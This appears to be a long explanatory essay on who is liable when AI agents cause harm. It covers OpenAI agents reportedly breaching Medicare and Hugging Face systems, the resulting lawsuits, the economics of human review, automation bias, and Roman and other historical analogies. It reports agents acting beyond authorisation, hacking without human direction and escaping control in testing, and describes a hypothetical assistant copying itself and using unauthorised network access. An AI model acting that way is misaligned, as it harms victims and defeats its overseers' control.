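In 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, entered computer systems without permission. In June, one breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, others entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Everyone who sought an explanation went to OpenAI, and none of the legal action reported by the start of December 2026 treats the agents themselves as responsible.

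American officials began by sending letters to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In August, a coalition of state attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, demanded answers. In a letter quoted by City & State PA (2026), they wrote that the company might have broken state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. In September, members of a Senate subcommittee sent him their own questions, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*.

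After the Hugging Face hack, a public interest law group sued OpenAI on the principle that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group asked the court to stop the agents from hacking again, and OpenAI said the case had no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

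California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Bonta accuses them of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. The larger figure is not a count of successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

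Bonta wants an injunction, an order to end the alleged nuisance, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation proven. If a court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people affected, so the total could be much larger. The injunction may matter more, since it would force OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

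OpenAI wrote in August that highly capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". AB 316 would stop it from using this as a defence to an ordinary claim for harm, but a court would have to decide whether the statute also covers a state's public nuisance suit. OpenAI could still argue that it had not foreseen the attack. Bonta has already called the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

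Australia has so far punished nobody. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a partly machine-compiled digest of news reports on Head Topics, reports that federal police told a parliamentary inquiry they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also reports that the agent broke no current law and that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences. Prosecution is difficult because serious crimes usually require intention or recklessness. A court cannot find either in software that is not a legal person, and both may be hard to prove against staff who did not know what the agent was doing.

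The government now wants to change the law. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported plans for a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties". Officials will also consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by AI. Under a similar offence in Britain's Bribery Act 2010, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors need not prove that its directors knew. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, compared AI to a gun, saying that nobody should be able to argue that they did not know the computer was loaded. The government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027, so the bill is unlikely to affect OpenAI's position over the June breach.

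In both countries, a company has had to answer. Altman received the letters, but California's suit names two organisations and no executive or engineer. If the state wins, OpenAI will pay, and limited liability will protect its investors. That does not settle whether the people in charge will have enough reason to supervise their agents.

### When nobody can be found

The Australian government knew whom to blame because OpenAI told it. The breach happened on 19 June, and OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August after reviewing old agent runs. The company reported it on 10 September by emailing a public inbox for security tips, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged to Australia's parliament that such notification is voluntary, and both said they would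 welcome a law requiring it, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*. An operator with less to lose could keep quiet, and its victim might never learn there was anyone to sue.

Sometimes too many people could be responsible for harm an AI agent causes. Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' agents and an outside mapping service. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the network has been using a defence contractor's access point. Each surviving system's account clears it of blame, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that approved the connection. The householder, three or more developers and the mapping service are all possible defendants,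 but the evidence linking any of them to the decision is gone. Identity schemes for agents aim to preserve that evidence.

Harm can also occur when all the principals are known and none of them did anything wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. The problem is worst on the open internet, where agents interact with strangers' agents and no central authority sets the rules. If every operator took reasonable care and no product was defective, a victim could identify every operator and still lose in negligence and product liability.

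The extreme case is an agent whose owner has died or abandoned it. American courts let a plaintiff sue an unnamed defendant and then demand records from hosting or payment companies, but this works only if the records lead to someone. A government can sometimes seize the agent's money, if it can find it. If these routes fail, the victim bears the loss. Road accidents used to raise the same problem, and British motor insurers now fund a bureau that compensates people hit by untraceable drivers. Neither AB 316 nor the EU Directive sets up a comparable fund for people harmed by untraceable AI agents.

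## Does liability make humans keep real oversight?

The last step of the safeguard argument is that a human who is liable for an AI system will stay in control of it. An owner who pays for the system's mistakes has a financial motive to look for them, and that motive grows stronger as mistakes cost more and checks cost less.

### What a review is worth

Suppose an AI agent handles bookings for a travel firm, and the firm pays $2,000 in compensation for each mistake that isn't caught. A member of staff can review a booking for $20 and catches every mistake. If the agent gets 2% of bookings wrong, each review avoids $40 in compensation on average. Then the firm installs a better model that gets only 0.5% wrong. A review now avoids only $10 in compensation and still costs $20, so the firm stops reviewing. The break-even error rate is 1%.

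A review saves the owner money when r × p × L > c, where p is the system's error rate, r is the share of errors the reviewer catches, L is what a missed error costs the owner, and c is the cost of the review. For example, if a review costs $20 and a missed booking error costs the firm $2,000 in compensation, a perfect reviewer is worth paying only when the agent gets more than 1% of bookings wrong. If the reviewer catches only half the errors, this break-even rate rises to 2%. If instead the reviewer is perfect but only one wronged customer in four claims compensation, a missed error costs the firm $500 on average, and the break-even rate is 4%.

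An owner who stops reviewing when the error rate is 0.5% is not reckless. With 10,000 bookings a month, the firm pays $100,000 for 50 mistakes instead of $200,000 for reviewers, and its customers are compensated. Most economists who study accident law would approve, because they want liability to produce only precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. But this means owners have less reason to watch an AI system as it improves.

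A cautious owner might still review one booking in twenty, at an average cost of $1 per booking, to see whether the error rate was rising. Review is also worthwhile when the stakes are high. If a mistake could cost $2 million, a $20 check is worth paying for at any error rate above 0.001%. So liability gives owners good reason to review the few decisions that could ruin them, but much less reason to review the thousands of small ones that make up most of running a business.

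### Owners with too little to lose

The calculation assumes that the owner can pay for the harm. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm, and a $60,000 precaution, perhaps a team that monitors it around the clock, would remove the risk. The expected harm is $100,000, so an owner who could pay the full $10 million would buy the precaution. A company with $1 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $10,000 and it is financially better off without the precaution. It would need more than $6 million in assets before the precaution made financial sense.

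Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when its assets fall short of the harm it causes. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the problem in 1986, and Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, restates his result that such a company's liability is in practice limited to the money a claimant can reach, whatever a court awards. A large company can exploit this limit through the kind of thinly funded subsidiary that Ohio's bill would let courts look behind.

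Insurance could restore the motive for oversight, since an insurer with enough money to pay claims would charge more to customers who did not monitor their systems, or refuse to cover them. But this works only if coverage is available. Bauer reports that insurers' exclusions for generative AI took effect in January 2026, which leaves many providers with only their own capital to back their promises.

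### A loss nobody can sue for

Even a solvent owner pays only for harm, and losing control of a business is not harm that a court compensates. If the AI manager of the bicycle-parts company keeps choosing good suppliers and paying them on time, no customer or supplier has a claim against the owner, no matter how little she understands what it does or how much she depends on it.

A firm that lets its human managers go may make it slightly harder for every other firm to hire one later, because fewer people learn the work. Nobody can sue over that harm. Gradual disempowerment would consist largely of choices like the firm's.

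Liability might even discourage human control. Once a system outperforms the staff, a firm would have to justify an employee's override that caused an injury, while a firm that followed the system could cite the system's record. Lawyers might then advise firms against overrides.

### Lawyers who did not check

Liable people may not check as often as the calculation recommends, and lawyers are a good test of whether they do. A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court is responsible for its contents, whatever tool drafted it. Looking up a cited case takes minutes, and the other side has strong reason to look it up too.

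Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material that generative AI invented, usually citations of nonexistent cases. At the end of 2025 it held about 712 decisions, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It held 1,398 in early May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October.

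Many of those entries concern people who represented themselves. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries involving lawyers and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to 12 October. The monthly rate in 2026 was about twice that of 2025.

These numbers cannot show what share of lawyers check their citations, because nobody knows how many used AI and verified everything. A few hundred cases is also a tiny fraction of the filings American courts receive. Part of the rise must come from wider use of AI and from judges who know what to look for. But personal liability and embarrassing publicity have not stopped lawyers from filing AI-generated citations they haven't checked. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalled naively hoping that the first famous case, in 2023, would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake.

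The penalties are often modest. Among the 587 entries for American lawyers, Vaquill found 158 with a payment of more than $1, with a median of $3,000, and 116 with a professional sanction. If checking a brief's citations takes $300 worth of a lawyer's time, a $3,000 penalty alone justifies the work only when the chance of filing a fake citation and being caught exceeds 10%. But lawyers also risk their reputation and licence, and AI tools make mistakes often enough that checking should be an easy decision. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found invented material in 17% to 33% of answers from specialist legal tools, which retrieve real documents before they respond.

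Some lawyers kept filing false citations after a judge had warned them. *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) describes a New York trademark case in which a defence lawyer filed a brief citing 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. The judge ordered him to explain, and his explanation contained another false citation. She warned him, and a later brief contained one more. He had run the original brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, and in October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

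That lawyer set up a review process with no human in it. Florida has since changed its court rules to require filings to include a statement verifying that the authorities they cite exist, according to UNC Law Library. Lawyers already had a duty to check this.

### Denials by the batch

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had less reason to be careful. In 2023 ProPublica reported that the company's PxDx system let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022 they rejected more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Becker's quoted a passage in which a former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit." Many states require an insurer's medical directors to review patient files.

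The episode predates current AI, but the incentive has not changed. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim usually pays nothing unless the patient appeals, and if the appeal succeeds, it often pays only what it already owed. Federal figures reported by PBS News Hour show that American insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and customers appealed about 0.2% of those denials. L in the formula was therefore close to zero.

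Patients on Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which mostly cover older people, appealed much more often. They challenged about one in five refusals to approve treatment in advance, and about 80% of those were reversed, according to a congressional inquiry covered by ProPublica. People probably appeal the refusals that look most mistaken, so the error rate across all refusals was presumably lower. Two members sued Cigna in California, alleging that it had broken state rules on fair review. Cigna replied that it used the technology to verify coding, The Hospitalist reported.

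### Code that outgrew its reviewers

The best measurements come from software companies, where every review leaves a record. A programmer normally submits a change as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year.

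They roughly managed it, and by the end about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers came to cover 84%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month, as before, and approved twice as many without comment.

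The decline in human review may have done the company little harm. Engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes did not lead to an unusual number of bug fixes in the following two weeks. But He and colleagues note that these measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that becomes hard to maintain. They also found that reviewers were as likely to look at an AI-labelled change as at another change by the same author in the same month. Human review declined because there was too much to read, which suggests that a firm could lose oversight without anybody deciding to trust the AI more.

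This was one firm, which had an unlimited budget for AI tools and set a target that rewarded volume. Public code shows a milder pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Humans other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and that rate held steady throughout. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, though the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors equally. For "fleet operators", the heaviest users of automation, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

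*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when people worked with AI agents on open-source projects, contributors with little ownership of the code got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The pattern was reversed for changes that humans wrote alone.

### Why a human who looks may still miss the error

A person can review every output and still accept the machine's answer too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy was 79.7% when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very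 experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Those figures can go into the formula for r. If a reviewer at the travel firm caught only 20% of the agent's mistakes, a $20 review would pay for itself only if the agent got more than 5% of bookings wrong. The experiment's error rate was high, and its radiologists were not treating real patients or risking a lawsuit, so the figure for a hospital could be quite different.

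The effect also appears in other settings. Bauer cites a trial in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. According to the report, the size of the bias seems to depend partly on accountability, which gives some support to the idea that liability helps.

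Doctors do not always defer to AI, either. In a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients for specialist appointments, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found that doctors wrote much the same notes whether or not they had the chatbot's report. They may have used their own judgment or ignored the report.

One remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which this reduced over-reliance, but participants preferred and trusted designs without this step. An employer could require it anyway, but would then be paying for slower work that its staff dislike. By the earlier calculation, it would do that only while errors stayed frequent or expensive.

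### Where liability has kept people checking

Evidence from some fields supports the safeguard argument. In the 1980s American anaesthetists faced high malpractice premiums, and their professional society began studying insurers' files on settled claims. In 1986 it adopted standards that required qualified staff to stay in the room throughout an operation and continually check the patient's oxygen, breathing and circulation. Deaths and premiums fell in the following years. Better monitoring equipment arrived at about the same time, so lawsuits were not the only cause.

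Insurers have done some inspections themselves. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866 when boiler explosions were common, sent engineers to examine the boilers it covered because it would have to pay if they burst.

A burst boiler or a death under anaesthetic is hard to miss and usually happens in a known place with a known operator, and one claim can cost more than years of inspections. Much the same is true of an accident at a chemical plant controlled by an AI system, but people wronged by an AI system that sets prices or screens job applicants may never find out.

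### The human who takes the blame

American rules hold pilots legally responsible for an aircraft even while software flies it. This looks like another success for liability, but Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) uses the same rules to show that a pilot may take the blame when a system that he or she only partly controlled fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human.

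Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency cooling pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water. They were wrong, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the gauge they relied on gave a misleading reading. Managers had also ignored persistent trouble with a clogged filter. Early press coverage still focused on operator error.

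Elish studied accounts of a few famous accidents, so she cannot say how common such cases are. A more recent case fits her description well. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor it. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber and later charged the driver.

An employer usually still pays damages for an employee's carelessness, so using a human monitor as a crumple zone shields a company mainly from criminal charges and public blame. That protection can be enough to make a poorly paid monitor worth hiring, even if the monitor lacks the time or information to catch errors.

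Laws that require human oversight can have the same effect. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to do the supervising the policies expect, and that the promise of supervision makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms. Vendors and agencies can then shift responsibility to front-line staff. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify each algorithm in advance, show evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and submit both to public review.

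### Europe's duty of oversight

The European Union's AI Act comes closer than liability law to requiring human control itself, because a regulator can enforce it before anyone is hurt. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in recruitment, credit scoring, education and the courts. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority.

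These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses just listed, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, Article 14 probably would not cover the AI manager of the bicycle-parts company, since choosing brake-pad suppliers is not a high-risk use.

Even where Article 14 applies, it will be hard to enforce. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that it requires overseers to be capable, while an inspector can see only procedure, such as a training certificate or a name on a rota. Overseers' ability to catch errors also declines when the system is good, because they get so little practice. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, adding a person who cannot in fact overturn the output does not take a system out of that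 category.

Overseers can also disregard a good system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who at first adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool but gradually returned to their old habits. A judge who ignores the tool would satisfy a rule that humans must be able to override it, though perhaps not the rule's purpose.

Bauer suggests that contracts could certify real oversight in the meantime. A provider would promise to pay a large sum if its work failed, and only a provider whose staff could still catch the AI's errors could afford to make that promise. The sum has to exceed the client's loss because some failures can't be proved. If a failure would cost the client $100,000 and the client could prove it only half the time, the provider must promise at least $200,000. A provider with $150,000 could not credibly do so.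 In the United States, courts generally limit such clauses to compensation, so the client could expect to collect only about $100,000.

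## What happened when people without legal capacity ran businesses?

Roman slaves could not own property, and creditors could not sue them, yet for centuries they ran shops, ships and banks. Roman magistrates had to decide who would pay when a slave broke a promise, much as courts now have to with AI agents. Authorised slaves in the Islamic world, married women in England and enslaved people in the American South also did business without the legal capacity for it. Unlike software, these were human beings, and the law wronged them by denying them that capacity. Slave owners took the profits and enforced the arrangement with violence. These cases bear on AI only in showing how much people could do, and how much influence they could gain, while a court would have ruled that everything in their possession belonged to somebody else.

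### The slave's fund

Roman law denied legal capacity to others besides slaves. Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2014) describe the family, rather than the individual, as Rome's basic legal entity in *Incomplete Organizations*. The oldest living man in the male line owned whatever his slaves and children, even his adult sons, acquired. Prominent Romans looked down on trade and left much of it to slaves, many of whom Roman armies had captured in places such as Greece, where trade was more respected.

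Roman masters often gave a slave who ran a business a peculium, a fund that the slave managed and the master owned. The rules survive in the Digest, a sixth-century collection of legal opinions. Scholars often criticise Samuel Scott's old translation, *The Digest or Pandects* (1932), but the main rules are clear. A peculium could contain goods, land, debts that customers owed, and other slaves, who might have funds of their own. The slave could not create a peculium by recording it in his accounts. The master had to set property aside, and he could add to the fund, reduce it or take it away. He needed a general idea of what was in it but did not have to know the details.

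When the slave died, the fund went back to the master. Hansmann and colleagues note that some masters promised to free a slave once the fund had grown by a certain amount.

Some slaves in this position handled large sums of money. Musicus Scurranus, a slave of the emperor Tiberius, was a treasurer for the province around Lyon. According to an inscription, sixteen of his own slaves were with him when he died in Rome, including a doctor, two cooks and a man who managed his business deals.

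Callistus, who became bishop of Rome in the early third century, had once been the slave of a Christian named Carpophorus. In a hostile account of his career, his rival Hippolytus claims that Carpophorus gave Callistus money to open a bank, that widows and other Christians deposited their savings there, and that the money vanished. Callistus fled, but Carpophorus caught him and put him to work on a treadmill. The depositors then went to Carpophorus for their money, because they had trusted the bank on account of his name.

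### What the master had to pay

Roman lawyers reasoned much like those depositors. At first a master was not liable for his slave's contracts, according to Abatino, Dari-Mattiacci and Perotti in *Early elements of the corporate form* (2009). Later the praetor, the magistrate in charge of private lawsuits, gave creditors several ways to sue the master. Gaius explains each of them in *Gai Institvtiones or Institutes of Roman Law*, his second-century AD textbook for students.

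A master who had ordered the contract owed the whole debt, because the other party had relied on his credit rather than the slave's. He also owed the whole debt if he had appointed the slave to manage a shop or captain a ship and the debt arose from that business. The same rule applied if the manager was a free person or someone else's slave.

Without an order or an appointment, the master was liable only for whatever part of the money had gone to his benefit and, beyond that, up to the value of the slave's fund, the peculium. In Gaius's example, a slave borrows 10,000 sesterces, pays 5,000 to one of his master's creditors and spends the rest in some other way. The master owes the 5,000 paid to the creditor in full, and the other 5,000 only as far as the peculium will cover it. When valuing the peculium, the judge first subtracted whatever the slave owed the master.

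The master lost that advantage if he knew that the slave was trading with the fund and did not object. He then had to divide the trading stock and its profits among all the creditors, himself included, in proportion to what each had lent.

Suppose a slave's fund consists of trading stock worth 10,000 sesterces. Outside creditors have lent the business 16,000 and the master has lent it 4,000, and none of the money has been used for the master's benefit.

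| What the master did | Calculation | Outside creditors collect | Result for the master |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointed the slave as manager, or ordered the contracts | The whole debt | 16,000 | Loses the fund and pays 6,000 more |
| Knew of the trading and did not object | 10,000 × 16,000 ÷ 20,000 | 8,000 | Keeps 2,000 |
| Neither | 10,000 − 4,000 | 6,000 | Keeps 4,000 |

If the slave had spent 5,000 of the loans on repairing the master's house, the master in the last row would also owe that 5,000, for a total of 11,000.

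The remedies also differed in how they divided the money among creditors. Under the claim on the peculium, the creditor who won judgment first was paid first, so somebody with a claim of 6,000 could take everything. When the master had to distribute the trading stock, every creditor received the same proportion of what they were owed.

In this example, the less involved the master is in the business, the less he pays. Appointing the slave costs him 10,000 more than staying ignorant. Such a rule discourages owners from supervising, whereas the safeguard argument expects liability to encourage supervision. But a master who wanted a large business still did better to appoint a manager openly, because suppliers would presumably give more credit if they could claim against his whole estate rather than only a small fund.

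The jurists closed off the simplest ways to abuse the peculium. A master who emptied it in bad faith still owed the value of what he had removed. A creditor who had recovered only part of a debt could sue again if the peculium grew. A master who forbade people to deal with his slave remained liable up to the value of the peculium if they did so anyway.

### Managers who exceeded their instructions

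A master could avoid liability for a shop manager's unauthorized deals by posting a notice that limited or cancelled the manager's authority. Ulpian, a jurist of the early third century, required the notice to be clearly lettered, readable from the ground, in a conspicuous place in front of the shop, and in Greek or Latin, whichever the locals read. If rain or age destroyed the notice, the master was liable again. He was also liable if the manager took it down to deceive a customer, unless the customer took part in the fraud.

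Shipowners had even less protection. Merchants in a foreign port rarely had time to investigate a captain's authority, so the owner was liable for a substitute the captain appointed, even if the owner had forbidden him to use that person. If a captain borrowed money to repair the ship and later decided to keep the money, the owner still owed the debt, because he was to blame for choosing such a captain. But lenders had to know that the ship needed repairs, and the jurist Africanus doubted that a lender should recover a loan made to buy a sail on an island where none were for sale.

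A manager's authority could also grow through habit. Titianus Primus appointed a slave to lend money and take pledges. The slave also rented granaries, paid many people and guaranteed the debts of barley dealers, and then he ran away. When a creditor sued, Titianus replied that he had never appointed the slave for that business. The official in charge of Rome's food supply ruled against him, and the emperor upheld the ruling because Titianus seemed to have put the slave in charge of all these transactions.

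On the same reasoning, the bicycle-parts company would answer for any work that its software gradually took on while the owner let it.

### Whether this was limited liability

In 1984 the Italian scholar Andrea Di Porto argued that Romans had used slaves who managed a fund, called a peculium, as a form of business organisation. Several investors could own a slave together and put money into his peculium, each risking little more than that money, much as shareholders do. The claim started a long dispute, which Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci survey in *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-Run Businesses* (2020).

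Some critics doubt that the practice was common. Bürge argued that jointly owned slaves were often workers rather than managers, and that such a business was unstable because one owner could sue to have the common property divided. The French historian Jean Andreau objected to describing an ancient economy in modern terms. Montanari argued that liability was not truly limited because creditors could also claim whatever the master had gained. This objection seems weak, because repaying a gain returns money that had already left the business, so a master who had taken nothing out still could not lose more than the fund.

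Hansmann and colleagues accept that the master's liability was capped as long as he took no active part in managing the business. But they think the arrangement lacked a modern company's rule that business creditors have first claim on business assets. Suppose a master's only money is the 10,000 in his slave's fund. The business owes 10,000, and the master personally owes 30,000 to people who lent him money for his election campaign. In a modern company, the business creditors would be repaid in full before the campaign lenders got anything. In Rome, on this reading, the two groups would share the fund in proportion to their debts, and the business creditors would get only 2,500. Hansmann and colleagues call this an "anti-entity" because it left business creditors worse off than if the assets had not been separated at all.

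The Roman sources do not settle whether creditors of an ordinary peculium had priority. Hansmann and colleagues infer that they did not, because jurists specifically gave priority to creditors of the special fund that soldiers could keep out of their pay. Jurists would have had no need to say this about soldiers if every peculium had worked that way. Di Porto believed that ordinary business creditors had priority too. Creditors of one business had at least some protection from creditors of another. Ulpian thought that if a slave kept one shop in central Rome and another across the Tiber, each shop's creditors should share only in that shop's stock.

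Surviving texts and inscriptions point mostly to small and medium-sized businesses. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci say this was because owners could not easily tell what the slave was doing with their money, and lenders could not easily tell whether the fund would cover their loans. The praetor's remedies eased both problems without removing them. In their 2009 paper with Perotti, they found that the arrangement had the main features of a modern company, which Romans achieved by building the business around a "nonperson".

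The limit on a master's liability could have severe consequences for the slave. If a slave stole or injured somebody, the master could pay the damages or hand the slave over to the victim. Gaius explains that it would be unjust for the master to lose more than the slave's body. The claim followed the slave to any new owner. If his master freed him, he gained legal capacity, and the victim could sue him directly for a wrong he had committed as a slave.

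### Authorised slaves and slave soldiers

Islamic law developed its own rules for slaves who traded. In the Hanafi school, one of the four main schools of Sunni law, a master could authorise a slave to trade, and the permission covered trade in general even if the master had meant only one kind of goods. He had to make any withdrawal of the permission known in the market, for much the same reason that Ulpian wanted legible notices.

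The Hanafi jurists attached the business's debts to the slave who ran it. If the stock did not cover them, creditors could ask a judge to sell the slave and divide the price, unless the master chose to pay. Creditors could not take the master's other property. In Rome a master could hand over a slave to settle a claim for theft or injury, but Hanafi law extended this kind of liability to business debts. The slave could own none of the business, and if it failed he could be sold away from his home and family.

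Muslim rulers also bought boys as soldiers, many of them Turks from the steppe. Rulers valued these recruits partly because the boys had no local relatives, land or followers, and so depended on the ruler for everything. In 861 Turkish guards murdered the caliph al-Mutawakkil in Samarra. In 1250 the slave regiments of Egypt, called Mamluks ("owned"), killed the sultan Turanshah and took over the state. They and their successors ruled until the Ottoman conquest of 1517.

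Most of the men who ruled were legally no longer slaves, because masters usually freed them at the end of their training. But later biographers of the jurist Izz al-Din ibn Abd al-Salam recount that in the 1240s he found that several of Egypt's leading commanders had never been validly freed. He refused to recognise their purchases, sales or marriages, and insisted on auctioning the commanders for the benefit of the treasury so that they could be freed. They were furious, and one reportedly went to his house with a sword, but they eventually submitted.

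The biographers admired the jurist and may have embellished the story. If it is broadly true, the commanders had been governing Egypt while the law classed them as property. Their incapacity gave a determined judge some influence over them, because they wanted valid contracts and marriages. He used that influence to make them legally free, but they stayed in command. Earlier rulers had expected men without family or property to stay dependent, but the soldiers had weapons, training and loyalty to one another, none of which required legal title.

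### Married women in trade

English common law merged a wife's legal existence into her husband's. Her money and goods became his, and she could not make a binding contract or sue without him. Many wives still ran shops, taverns and workshops. When a wife bought stock with her husband's approval, the law treated her as his agent and he owed the price, so a woman without legal capacity could still bind someone else to a contract. The stock belonged to him, and his creditors could seize it for debts that had nothing to do with her.

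A custom of the City of London gave some married women more legal capacity. If a wife carried on her own trade and her husband took no part in it, the city's courts treated her as a single woman in that trade. She could make contracts, and her creditors had to pursue her, not her husband. But in *Beard v Webb* (1800), judges held that the custom did not let anyone sue such a woman in the royal courts at Westminster without also suing her husband.

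The custom benefited husbands and suppliers as well as the women. A husband avoided debts he had not run up, and a supplier knew whom to sue. Commercial convenience could thus give limited legal capacity to people whom the general law still regarded as incapable, long before Parliament accepted that they had a right to it. An 1870 act let wives keep their own earnings, and an 1882 act let them own property and make contracts relating to it.

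Wives and Roman slaves were in very different positions. A wife was a free person with a family, a reputation and usually some protection against violence, even if that protection was weak. She regained full legal capacity if her husband died.

### Property that no court would protect

Enslaved Americans could not legally own anything. South Carolina's slave code of 1740 also allowed the seizure of boats, horses, cattle and hogs that enslaved people kept for their own use. Many enslaved people kept animals and crops anyway.

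In *The Claims of Kinfolk* (2003), the historian Dylan Penningroth documents how American slaves owned property even though the law did not allow them to. One of his main sources is the records of the Southern Claims Commission, which Congress set up in 1871 to compensate Southerners who had stayed loyal to the Union and whose goods its army had taken. Some claimants were former slaves who asked for payment for horses, hogs, wagons and corn they had owned while enslaved. When the commissioners asked how a slave could have owned a horse, claimants explained that in coastal areas such as Liberty County, Georgia, they had worked by the task, and had raised crops and animals for themselves once the day's task was done. Relatives, neighbours and some former masters testified about who had owned what.

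Penningroth's account of how this worked without courts is the most relevant part for AI. People established ownership publicly, by marking their animals, using them openly and relying on kin and neighbours to confirm whose they were. Masters generally respected these claims because people who raised some of their own food cost less to feed and had more to lose by running away. But a master who changed his mind could take everything, and no court would hear a complaint. He could also sell the enslaved owner to another state.

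People without legal capacity therefore still traded, saved, employed others and gained influence. Someone with a better claim could seize whatever they had built, but this kept them under control only where that person could enforce the claim. A plantation owner had patrols, courts and the militia behind him. Turanshah had a good title to rule Egypt, but his soldiers killed him. An owner's ability to cut off an AI system's accounts is the modern equivalent of a master's power to take back the fund, but it gives little control to an owner whose business cannot run without the system.

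### The Roman rules applied to software

Several writers have proposed applying Roman rules to software. In a 2008 article, the English solicitor Andrew Katz compared trading programs with Roman slaves, noting that both could make deals without being persons in law, and considered the peculium as a model. The Italian legal scholar Ugo Pagallo developed the idea of a "digital peculium" in *The Laws of Robots* (2013). An owner would assign a robot or program a fund to back its contracts. One bad decision by the robot or program would not ruin the owner, and the other party would know that some money was available.

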